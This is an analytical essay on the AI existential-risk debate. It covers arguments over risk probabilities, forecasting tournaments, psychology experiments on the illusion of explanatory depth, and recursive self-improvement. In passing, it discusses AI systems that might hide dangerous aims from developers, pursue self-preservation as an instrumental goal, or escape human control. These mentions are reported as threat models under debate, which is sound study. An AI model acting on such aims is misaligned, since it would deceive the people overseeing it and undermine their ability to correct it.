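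Cowen also thought people become so frightened because destroying things is easier than creating them, and the end of the world is easier to describe than how a complicated society would adapt. So the longer they argue about the future from first principles, in his view, the more pessimistic they become, and they talk themselves into an "illusion of predictability". Yudkowsky made much the same criticism of others, and Cowen aimed it partly at him. The warning is sensible, though a disaster that is easy to describe may still happen.

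Cowen's case for building AI also depended on his view that people could not stay as they were. Most living Americans had known only a period of American dominance without radical technological change, and he expected that period to end whatever anyone did about AI. He therefore asked whether people would get something in return for the upheaval. He thought AI would provide cheap intelligence, help with other threats to human survival and extend America's lead over China, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement to slow down. He concluded that "we should take the plunge". He still supported work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, and had funded some of it.

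The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy is to reason that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander tried to find a better version of Cowen's argument and rejected three. One was that people have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none has killed everyone, so AI probably won't. But he could also count about a dozen times that a more intelligent species had replaced its predecessor, as *Homo erectus* replaced *Homo habilis*, and each time the predecessor died out. The risk would be about 0% based on the inventions and about 100% based on the species, and Cowen had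 given no reason to prefer either comparison.

Another version treats extinction as one of many equally likely outcomes. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or travellers who need uranium, so if we can list 100 possibilities, this argument puts the chance that they kill us at 1%. Anyone could lower that estimate by thinking up more harmless stories. Alexander also rejected the idea that an unproven danger counts as zero. Early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors had no evidence either way about whether the virus spread between people.

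These replies show that uncertainty doesn't imply safety, but they don't address Cowen's claim that holding back isn't safe either. Yet to know that going ahead is better, Cowen has to predict that AI's benefits will be immense, that China would gain from an American delay and that governments can't agree on limits. If nobody can foresee the medium-term results of a radical technology, he should doubt these predictions too. His examples of fire and printing also benefit from hindsight, because people can be grateful for them only if humanity survived them.

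Cowen argued again in March 2026, in The Free Press, that America's enemies won't put brakes on AI even if America does. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that Cowen has also been challenging people who fear AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias replied that most of the investment advice he had heard from them was bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. That advice is consistent with fearing AI, because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and AI probably has to become very capable before it can be very dangerous.

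Alexander's own rule for total ignorance also has a problem. He wrote that someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as the claim that "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. But suppose someone who knows nothing about AI considers three statements: that it will kill everyone, that it will change very little, and that it will make most people's lives much better. At most one of these can be true, so they can't all have a probability of 50%. The probability each one gets depends on how we divide up the possibilities, just as it did with the aliens.

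Pure ignorance therefore doesn't imply a risk of 1% or of 50%. Alexander reached his own estimate, a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, after thinking about the subject for a long time. In *My AI Opinions*, a later post on Astral Codex Ten, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2034 and called recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his model. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, drew the more modest conclusion that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

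### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates like Alexander's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways a forecaster might justify such a number to a sceptic:

- The forecaster could use similar past events, as an insurer uses the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough. The Industrial Revolution and the extinction of other animals tell us nothing about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
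- A reliable theory could supply the number. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can calculate from them how often large ones should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.
- The forecaster could ask people to trust her judgement because of her record. But a good record on elections doesn't show that she can predict extinction, and it is extremely hard to score forecasts of very rare events.

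The estimates vary widely. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with records of accurate forecasting) tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

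Their objection is also about legitimacy. They believe a government that restricts people's freedom owes those people reasons they could reasonably be expected to accept, and one forecaster's intuition isn't such a reason. This matters more when the stakes are high, because if officials multiply billions of deaths by even a 1% chance, the result can seem to justify stopping AI development altogether, even though the 1% may be a guess.

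Unlike Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) don't recommend going ahead with AI regardless. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that AI's unpredictable social effects make it a more serious challenge, because governments can't rely on "the false comfort of prediction".

In 2024, however, they said that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. He agreed that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

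Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in their essay when they argue that people who want to restrict freedom have to justify their estimates first. This is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it settles only who has to make the argument, not how large the risk is. Tarar goes further in *Red teaming existential risk from AI* and argues that estimates should start from zero, since humans have never gone extinct. That record is weak evidence, because no human could have observed anything else.

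### An average of three guesses

Refusing to name a probability doesn't make the risk small. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. This is like picking one of three boxes at random and drawing a ticket from it, where each box holds 1,000 tickets and the boxes have 1, 10 and 100 losing tickets. Since 111 of the 3,000 tickets lose, her overall chance of catastrophe is 3.7%.

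Two times out of three, she will choose a box with a risk of 1% or less. But the box with 100 losing tickets accounts for 90% of her overall risk and raises the average well above her middle estimate.

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and stresses that the risk of an AI catastrophe is more likely than not to be under 3%. As the boxes show, the average can still be above 3%. The average is what matters to someone deciding how much to pay to avoid drawing a ticket.

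It's less clear how to combine the three numbers if they are the opinions of three experts. In the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, people gave reasonable arguments both for a simple average and for the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme opinions less influence. For these numbers, the geometric mean is about 1%.

The more serious objection is that nobody has counted any tickets. The three percentages and their equal weights are made up, and the average depends almost entirely on the highest percentage. If that were 2%, the average would be about 1%, and if it were 50%, the average would be 17%. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that the average of three guesses is another guess. The example gives no reason to think that the risk from AI is 3.7%.

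Admitting to being unsure limits what someone can consistently believe about the risk. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is 10%, her overall estimate can't be below 1%. To get down to one in a million, she would have to be almost certain that every argument for a substantial risk is wrong.

On his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander used a game to illustrate how hard such confidence is to justify. Each false statement costs the player $1 million. Few people would want to play it with statements about the next century of AI, whether those statements predicted certain doom or certain safety.

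### Reversible steps and better information

Even a reliable estimate of the risk wouldn't be enough for a government to decide what to do. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay pointed out that policymakers need to know how much a measure would change the risk. For example, astronomers might say that an asteroid has almost no chance of killing everyone because engineers would deflect it, but that low estimate wouldn't be a reason to cancel the deflection.

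Without good estimates, it makes sense to prefer steps that people can reverse and to pay for information before taking steps that they can't. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units, a pause in AI development would lose 50 but remove the danger completely, and the risk is again equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The expected loss without a pause is 37 units, which is less than the 50 lost by pausing. But if a study could first reveal the true risk, the government would pause only if it was 10%. The expected loss would fall to about 20 units, which makes the study worth almost 17. These figures are made up, like the others, but with any figures, information is valuable if it might change a decision and arrives in time to do so.

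Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe an asteroid that astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They think research could also reduce the uncertainty about whether AI might catastrophically pursue the wrong aims, and they want governments to make this a policy goal. They also recommend "no regret" measures that should help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, reports of AI accidents and whistleblower protections.

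It can be hard to tell which steps are reversible. No government can recall an openly released AI model once people have downloaded it. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour open release because it prevents a few companies from holding all the power, but they admit that it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* warns that controls on AI could permanently expand government power. But it also describes how the courts and the executive branch rolled back US restrictions on encryption software.

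Narayanan and Kapoor have also changed their emphasis as AI has advanced. In their 2025 guide, they explained that they had said little about recursive self-improvement because an AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. They also thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it. In his July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that their framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern.

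By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were starting an organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and provide early warning of it (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

Narayanan had suggested in September that governments would do better to regulate fully autonomous self-improvement than to limit computing power, because humans could lose control of a process that no longer involves them. In 2024, he and Kapoor had argued against restrictions on AI development, and this would be such a restriction, although a much narrower one. Justifying it doesn't require an estimate of the probability of extinction.

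### The questions that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to four factual questions:

- Do people overrate their understanding? Yudkowsky and his critics both accuse their opponents of this. If people are usually good at judging what they can explain, neither side can assume that the other has fooled itself.
- Are expert forecasts calibrated? If they are, governments have more reason to use experts' estimates, at least for similar events. If not, Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger, and confident dates for an intelligence explosion deserve less trust.
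- Can experts predict what AI systems will do? Yudkowsky expects a dangerous aim to go unnoticed until it's too late, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can detect and correct deception as they would other engineering faults.
- Does AI research accelerate itself? Thorstad expects diminishing returns to prevail, while the growth equation allows for either a slowdown or an explosion.

Anthropic commissioned METR to try to answer the last question. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. It said the estimate was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report.

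If the estimate is right, AI is already speeding up its own development considerably. But a doubling of speed could be a one-time gain or the beginning of an explosion. METR would have to repeat the measurement to see whether the speedup keeps growing.

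## Do people overrate their understanding?

Yudkowsky and his critics each accuse the other side of thinking they understand something they couldn't explain. Psychologists have tested ordinary people for this error by asking them how well they understand a familiar device, having them explain it, and then asking again.

### Zips, can openers and film plots

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil introduced this method in 2002, in the work that gave the illusion of explanatory depth its name. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and the philosopher Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, both describe the procedure:

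1. The participants learn to use a scale from 1 to 7, on which 1 is a very vague understanding and 7 a very thorough one. To show what the numbers mean, the experimenters give them sample explanations of a crossbow at levels 1, 4 and 7.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step account of how four of these work, in which each step has to cause the next, and then rate their understanding again.
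4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and give another rating. For a lock, the question might be how to pick it.
5. They read a short explanation by an expert and rate once more how much they knew at the start.

The first experiment had only 16 participants, all Yale students. Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly in each of several studies, and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Researchers later calculated from two of the original studies that ratings fell by 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating before the explanation was higher than about 69% of the ratings after it.

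The fall in self-rated understanding varies a good deal between devices. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* reports results from an earlier sample of 51 people who explained five devices. The effect size was 0.37 for a can opener, 0.67 for a zip and 0.83 for a car's ignition, and one of the five devices showed no significant fall.

Rozenblit and Keil also asked about facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and the plots of films. People judged their knowledge of these much more accurately. According to *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011), the illusion was absent for procedures and greatly diminished for facts and stories. The experiments therefore show a particular weakness in judging one's understanding of causal mechanisms, rather than a tendency to overrate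 all knowledge.

This difference matters for Good's argument because people can learn an account of self-improvement as a story. Someone who can repeat his three steps in order has good reason to think she knows the argument, just as she knows the plot of a film. But she may conclude from this that she could explain how one AI would improve the next, and people tend to overrate that kind of knowledge. A sceptic who can recite the reasons returns will diminish may make the same mistake.

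### Why the feeling of understanding misleads

Ylikoski defines understanding as an ability. The more questions people can answer about what would happen if things were different, the better they understand something. The *sense* of understanding is only a feeling, and people can have it long before they have the ability. The feeling is still useful because it helps people decide when to stop looking for more information. Nobody needs to know everything about zips to do up a coat.

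Keil suggested four reasons why it does:

- People don't notice how much they are reading off the object in front of them, and so they overestimate how much of it they carry in their heads.
- They confuse levels of explanation. Someone who knows that brakes stop a car may feel that he also knows what the brake lines and pads do.
- An explanation has no obvious end, so it is hard to check whether one's own is complete.
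- People rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't.

Most of this carries over to self-improving AI. "AI designs better AI" describes what a process does at the highest level and leaves out the parts. Few people could say what a complete explanation of an intelligence explosion would contain, and fewer have ever had to give one. But the illusion might be weaker for AI than for bicycles. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with mostly visible parts. Nobody can see how a neural network works by looking at it, so people may be more modest about AI to begin with.

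Some of the overrating may come from how people interpret the question. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that a person who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Half of the students saw a picture of each device whole, and the other half saw it open or in pieces. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for devices shown whole and 4.22 for those shown open or in pieces. Students rated 40 of the 41 devices higher when they were shown whole, and the spray bottle's ratings were almost the same either way.

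The students in this experiment didn't have to explain anything, and the two groups presumably knew about the same amount. Those who saw a whole stapler seem to have been thinking partly about how to use it. In a second experiment without pictures, students who had answered true-or-false questions about mechanisms also gave lower ratings than students who had answered questions about functions.

The same ambiguity could affect what people say about AI. Someone who uses a language model every day may say that he understands it well, and be right if he means that he knows how to get good answers from it. An engineer may mean that she knows how to train one. Neither is necessarily claiming to know why the model gives one answer and not another, which a mechanistic explanation would have to supply. We would need to know which question they thought they were answering before we could say they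 were under an illusion. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had less reason to misread the question, because the crossbow examples had shown them what sort of understanding the experimenters meant.

People also mistake other people's understanding for their own. Wilson describes experiments in which people read about made-up phenomena and rated their own understanding higher if they were told that scientists understood the phenomena. People who assume that AI companies know how their models work may feel better informed for that reason alone. Irrelevant detail can have a similar effect. In a study that Zemla and Corral cite, people became more confident that they could land a plane safely after watching a video of a pilot landing one, although a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". A vivid scenario of AI taking over the world or curing every disease might make readers feel that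 they know how it would happen.

### What the fall in ratings measures

When people in the experiments try to explain how a zip works and find that they can't, they change their opinion of how well they understand other things as well as zips. This makes it harder to read the result as a simple correction of what they thought they knew about zips.

In 2023, Ethan Meyers and colleagues had people explain one thing and then rate their understanding of six. Ratings also fell for the five things they hadn't explained, even when these were unrelated to the one they had. Wilson found a stronger effect with 69 students, who each rated twelve devices and explained six. All the devices started with an average rating of about 4.1. After the explanations, Wilson's averages work out to about 3.6 for the explained devices and 3.2 for the unexplained ones. She had predicted that ratings would fall less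 for the unexplained devices.

Perhaps the students drew a sensible general lesson, since someone who has just failed to explain a zip has some reason to doubt that she could explain a toaster. The order of the tasks may also have mattered, because Wilson's students re-rated the unexplained devices at the end, after six attempts at explaining something. But they may have just become cautious, or guessed that the experimenter wanted lower numbers. Meyers and colleagues also had a control group that copied out an explanation instead of writing one. Its ratings also fell, but by less, so part of the fall in ratings doesn't depend on finding a gap in one's own explanation.

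Wilson discusses another possible cause, regression to the mean. If someone rates her understanding of a zip at 7, some of that is likely to be random error, and her next rating will probably be closer to the average even if she has learned nothing about herself. This can't explain the whole result, though. Regression pulls low ratings up as well as high ones down, so a group's average changes little unless the experimenters picked people or devices with extreme ratings. And even if every rating in Wilson's experiment had drifted towards 4, the middle of the scale, the average could not have dropped from 4.12 to 3.40, the final average for all twelve devices. In a second experiment, Wilson also brought students back a week later, and explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than it had the first time.

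The students' written explanations are the best evidence that their ratings reflect something real. Wilson's assistants counted the causal links in each explanation, such as one part pushing another, and found that students whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more. Caution or a wish to please the experimenter would not obviously produce that pattern.

People therefore do seem to overrate their grasp of mechanisms, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of how much they overrate it. Scoring the explanation itself would be a better way to measure how well someone understands AI. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson did something like this with bicycles in 2006. Zemla and Corral report that most people, including many experts, couldn't correctly draw or pick out where the pedals, chain and frame go.

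### Whether experts are any better

Yudkowsky's charge is mostly about people who know a lot about computers, so results from asking students about zips may not apply to them. Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil tested the effect of education in *The Curse of Expertise* (2016). They found that graduates judged their understanding of everyday topics fairly well but overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, such as the laws of thermodynamics for physics graduates. Their explanation was that people remember having understood a subject and don't realise how much of the detail they have forgotten.

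This is direct evidence that studying a subject doesn't remove the illusion and may create one. But the "experts" had a degree in the subject, and many had presumably not used it for years. An engineer who trains language models for a living is less likely to have forgotten how training works. The finding may apply better to related subjects that an AI researcher once studied, such as economics or the philosophy of mind, which both sides of the dispute about self-improvement rely on.

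The evidence is mixed on whether people overrate their understanding more when they are expected to know a topic. Gaviria and Corredor cite an experiment in which people were more likely to overestimate their knowledge of a topic after researchers told them it belonged to their area of expertise. In their own earlier work, they found a larger illusion of understanding for historical topics that people thought one ought to know about. They tried to confirm this in the 2024 experiment with 255 students, some of whom had to memorise patterns of dots and syllables while rating their understanding. Neither the social pressure to know about a topic nor the extra mental load had a direct effect on the illusion. It would therefore be unwise to assume that AI researchers overrate their understanding because the public expects them to have answers.

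There is also some evidence in the experts' favour, because people who think more analytically show a smaller illusion. Psychologists measure analytic thinking with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people say the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Gaviria and Corredor describe research in which people who did well on such puzzles overestimated their understanding of commercial products less, and they found a similar relationship in their own experiment. AI researchers would probably do well on these puzzles, so they may be less prone to the illusion, though not immune to it.

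Ylikoski argues that working scientists are prone to the illusion, but he presents no new data. He notes that scientists have the same minds as everyone else, and that their training and journals focus far more on methods and data than on what makes an explanation good. They also depend on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they aren't competent to judge. His strongest point is that scientists at the edge of knowledge can't compare their explanation with a correct one, as Keil's participants did at the end of the experiment. All of this applies to AI research, where a specialist in training methods may have to trust a chip designer about how fast hardware can improve, and the designer may have to trust the specialist about training.

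### Models that predict well

In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) extend the argument to mathematical models. They claim that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that a precise model makes this worse when it predicts well, because successful prediction feels like knowing the cause. They rely on examples rather than an experiment.

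Isaac Newton is one example. In the 1690s, he had to say which of three outcomes was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. He correctly calculated that it was the first, but his explanation in words was wrong and would have given the wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who had checked only his prediction would have thought he understood the problem completely.

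Shiffrin and colleagues also point out that aircraft manufacturers test their wings in wind tunnels rather than relying on the equations of fluid dynamics alone. This is reasonable if the equations predict well but it isn't clear how far to trust them. Newton's mistake shows that even a very clever person working on a very simple problem can predict a result without explaining it correctly. But a single mistake doesn't show how common such mistakes are, and the essay is not an experimental result about scientists, despite Keil's involvement.

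AI researchers are in a similar position with scaling laws. They can often predict how far a model's loss will fall if they train it with ten times the computing power, but the formula doesn't explain why the loss falls or predict which abilities the model will gain. Someone who has watched such predictions come true for years may feel he knows what larger models will be like. The growth equation for AI research deserves more suspicion, because it has the precision that Shiffrin and colleagues warn about but doesn't yet have a record of successful predictions.

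Equations can create an illusion of understanding, but that is not a reason to avoid them. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026), a reply to Shiffrin and colleagues, recommends formal models as a way to expose such illusions. Whether a model exposes an illusion or creates one probably depends on whether the people who use it go on to test it.

### Explanations of AI systems

In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues studied how well people without technical training understood an AI system from explanations of its individual predictions. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and 107 took part online. Each explanation listed how much each piece of information had pushed a prediction up or down. For example, one might show that a loan applicant's income raised her score by 20 points and an unpaid bill lowered it by 30. The participants had to work out from such cases how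 the system behaved in general. They felt they understood it less well once the researchers examined their understanding.

Each of those explanations could be accurate and still give a user the wrong idea of the system as a whole. The unpaid bill might lower this applicant's score by 30 points but not affect a richer applicant's, and a user who has seen only the first case can't know that.

In 2024, Judith Sieker and colleagues found a related problem with AI that answers questions about pictures. They sometimes gave the system greyscale pictures, so it had no information about colour. They expected that people would notice this weakness more easily if the system explained its answers. But the explanations mostly made people think the system was more competent, however well it actually performed.

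Both studies used systems much weaker than today's, so we can't use their results to judge how well people understand current models. They also tested users, not the people who build AI. They add to the zip experiments by showing that reading someone else's explanation can raise people's confidence more than their knowledge, whereas writing their own tends to lower their confidence. If that still holds, asking a chatbot how it works may be a bad way for people to find out whether they understand it.

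### Familiarity and concern

The closest thing to a study of understanding in the debate about AI risk is a survey Severin Field published in 2025. He asked 111 AI experts which AI safety ideas they knew and how they reacted to arguments about risk. Most (78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas.

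A correlation between knowing the AI safety literature and worrying about AI could appear even if reading never changed anyone's mind, because worried people may be more likely to read it. Suppose 50 experts are worried about AI and 50 are not, and 40 of the worried experts read the literature but only 10 of the others do. Then 80% of those who have read it are worried, compared with 20% of those who haven't, even though it persuaded no one. So the correlation alone doesn't show that people who aren't worried would change their minds if they read more, though they might.

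Even if reading persuades people, it might persuade them of something false. People who can define the technical terms of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it than people who can't, but that isn't evidence that the planets affect people's careers. We have to examine the arguments about AI to learn whether they are good.

Field's survey measured whether experts knew certain terms, not how well they could explain the ideas behind them. An expert may have heard of instrumental convergence but be unable to say when a trained model would show it, while another who has never met the term may know a great deal about how models come to pursue goals. If Fisher and Keil are right that people overrate their understanding of subjects they once studied, experts who know the vocabulary of AI safety may be more likely to overrate their grasp of it. But people who dismiss an argument without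 knowing its main terms can hardly claim to have found the flaw in it. Field's result is a fair criticism of some sceptics, but it doesn't show that scepticism is wrong.

### Whether explaining changes opinions

If people on both sides of a debate overrate their understanding, asking them to explain how things work might bring them closer together. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) tested this in politics. They asked people how well they understood various policies, then had some explain step by step how a policy would work and others list reasons for it. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but listing reasons didn't. Those who explained a policy also became more moderate in their opinions of it. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that a mistaken sense of understanding contributes to political polarisation.

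The effect on ratings has held up better than the effect on opinions. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reports the same decline in self-rated understanding with a much larger sample, but says other researchers have not consistently found the change in opinions. It also describes an attempt to make people more open to a persuasive argument by exposing the illusion, which, as the title indicates, can have the reverse effect.

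The distinction between reasons and mechanisms is still useful in arguments about AI. A believer can list reasons to expect an explosion, such as the amount of code that AI now writes, and a sceptic can list reasons to doubt it, such as the shortage of chips. In the policy experiment, people who made lists like these felt as knowledgeable afterwards as before. It is harder to explain how one round of improvement leads to the next. But replications have been mixed, so attempting this explanation can't be relied on to make either side more moderate, and a person can admit that she understands less than she thought without changing her opinion.

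### Applying the test to self-improvement

None of these experiments asked people to explain how an AI would improve itself or escape human control, so they give only indirect evidence about the dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics. They make it likely that many people on both sides overrate how well they could explain the process, but they don't show which side does so more.

The later steps of Rozenblit and Keil's procedure would be hard to apply to an intelligence explosion, because they require a question with a known answer and an expert explanation that everyone accepts, and neither exists. Someone who lowered her rating after reading an account by Yudkowsky might have discovered her own ignorance or been misled by a mistaken account. Researchers could still use the earlier steps, asking believers and sceptics to rate their understanding, write out the mechanism they expect, and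 rate themselves again. Judges could then mark any steps that an explanation skips.

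## How good expert forecasts of AI progress have been

People who can't explain how AI would improve itself may still be good at predicting how fast it will improve. Experts have made such predictions since the 1950s, many of which can now be checked. The best-known early forecasts were far too optimistic. In recent years experts have more often underestimated progress, at least when predicting AI's scores on tests.

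### Always twenty years away

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967) that within a generation people would have substantially solved the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

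People remember these forecasts because they failed badly, which makes them poor evidence about experts in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching literature published since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range.

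Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was 16 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala found this range in 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled "expert" (34%) and 13 of the 33 they labelled "non-expert" (39%). The fifteen predictions that had failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala's data also didn't support the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

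They concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at this, but the comparison between experts and lay people rested on a mistake. As Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains, the data contained no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. An AI researcher who gave reasons for his date would therefore count as a non-expert. I. J. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong recalculated the results for four groups:

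| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The table doesn't show which group was right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them to the field rather than come from what they learned there.

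Grace's correction doesn't change the wide spread of predicted dates, most of which must be wrong. Later predictions also still resemble the ones that failed, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Someone who says every year that human-level AI is twenty years away will be wrong for decades and then right. A forecaster who gave the most common answer in 2010 was predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2035, and it is too early to call that prediction a failure.

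Armstrong and Sotala's better argument for distrusting the dates doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Somebody who predicts human-level AI in 2035 gets no such feedback. More recent forecasters have therefore worked mostly on smaller questions with nearer deadlines.

### Contests with short deadlines

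In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on four benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare systems. The most notable were MATH, a set of math competition problems, and MMLU. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that the first year's scores were so high that the forecasters had thought them very unlikely. He and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

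A larger set of questions gave a less one-sided result. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from the forecasting site Metaculus in 2019, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that the combined forecasts were too low for benchmarks but too high for computing power and the number of new research papers. Across all the questions, he found no bias in either direction. He also doubted that some of the measures had much to do with AI, such as one based on the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

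The Metaculus forecasts were overconfident in at least one respect. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the true value should fall below her median 50% of the time and below her 10th percentile 10% of the time. So when the true value is below her median, it should also be below her 10th percentile about one time in five. Prieto found that this happened more than half the time in the Metaculus forecasts.

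### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most thorough test so far comes from the tournament that produced the median extinction estimates of 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered up to 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four AI results that then occurred:

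| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups gave each of the four results less than a 50% chance of happening, and the superforecasters gave the lower probability every time. To estimate how surprised each group should have been overall, we might multiply its probabilities. For the superforecasters, 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 is about 0.00003, or 1 in 32,000. For the experts, the product is about 0.002, or 1 in 500.

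But multiplying is correct only if the four results were independent, and they probably weren't. Developers run the same language models on all three written tests, and better reasoning also helps with Olympiad problems. If language models improve faster than a forecaster expects, her forecasts will be too low on all four questions, so the four misses may come from one large mistake about language models. If the results were linked as closely as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% (1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (1 in 12) for the experts.

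Whether the results were independent also affects how much credit the experts deserve for being less wrong than the superforecasters. If they were independent, the results were about 65 times more probable under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', but the ratio is less than four if they were effectively a single event.

Another reason for caution is that the forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters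 did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. So the experts' advantage on AI could come from knowing the field, or from an optimism about their own subject that happened to be right for AI in those years.

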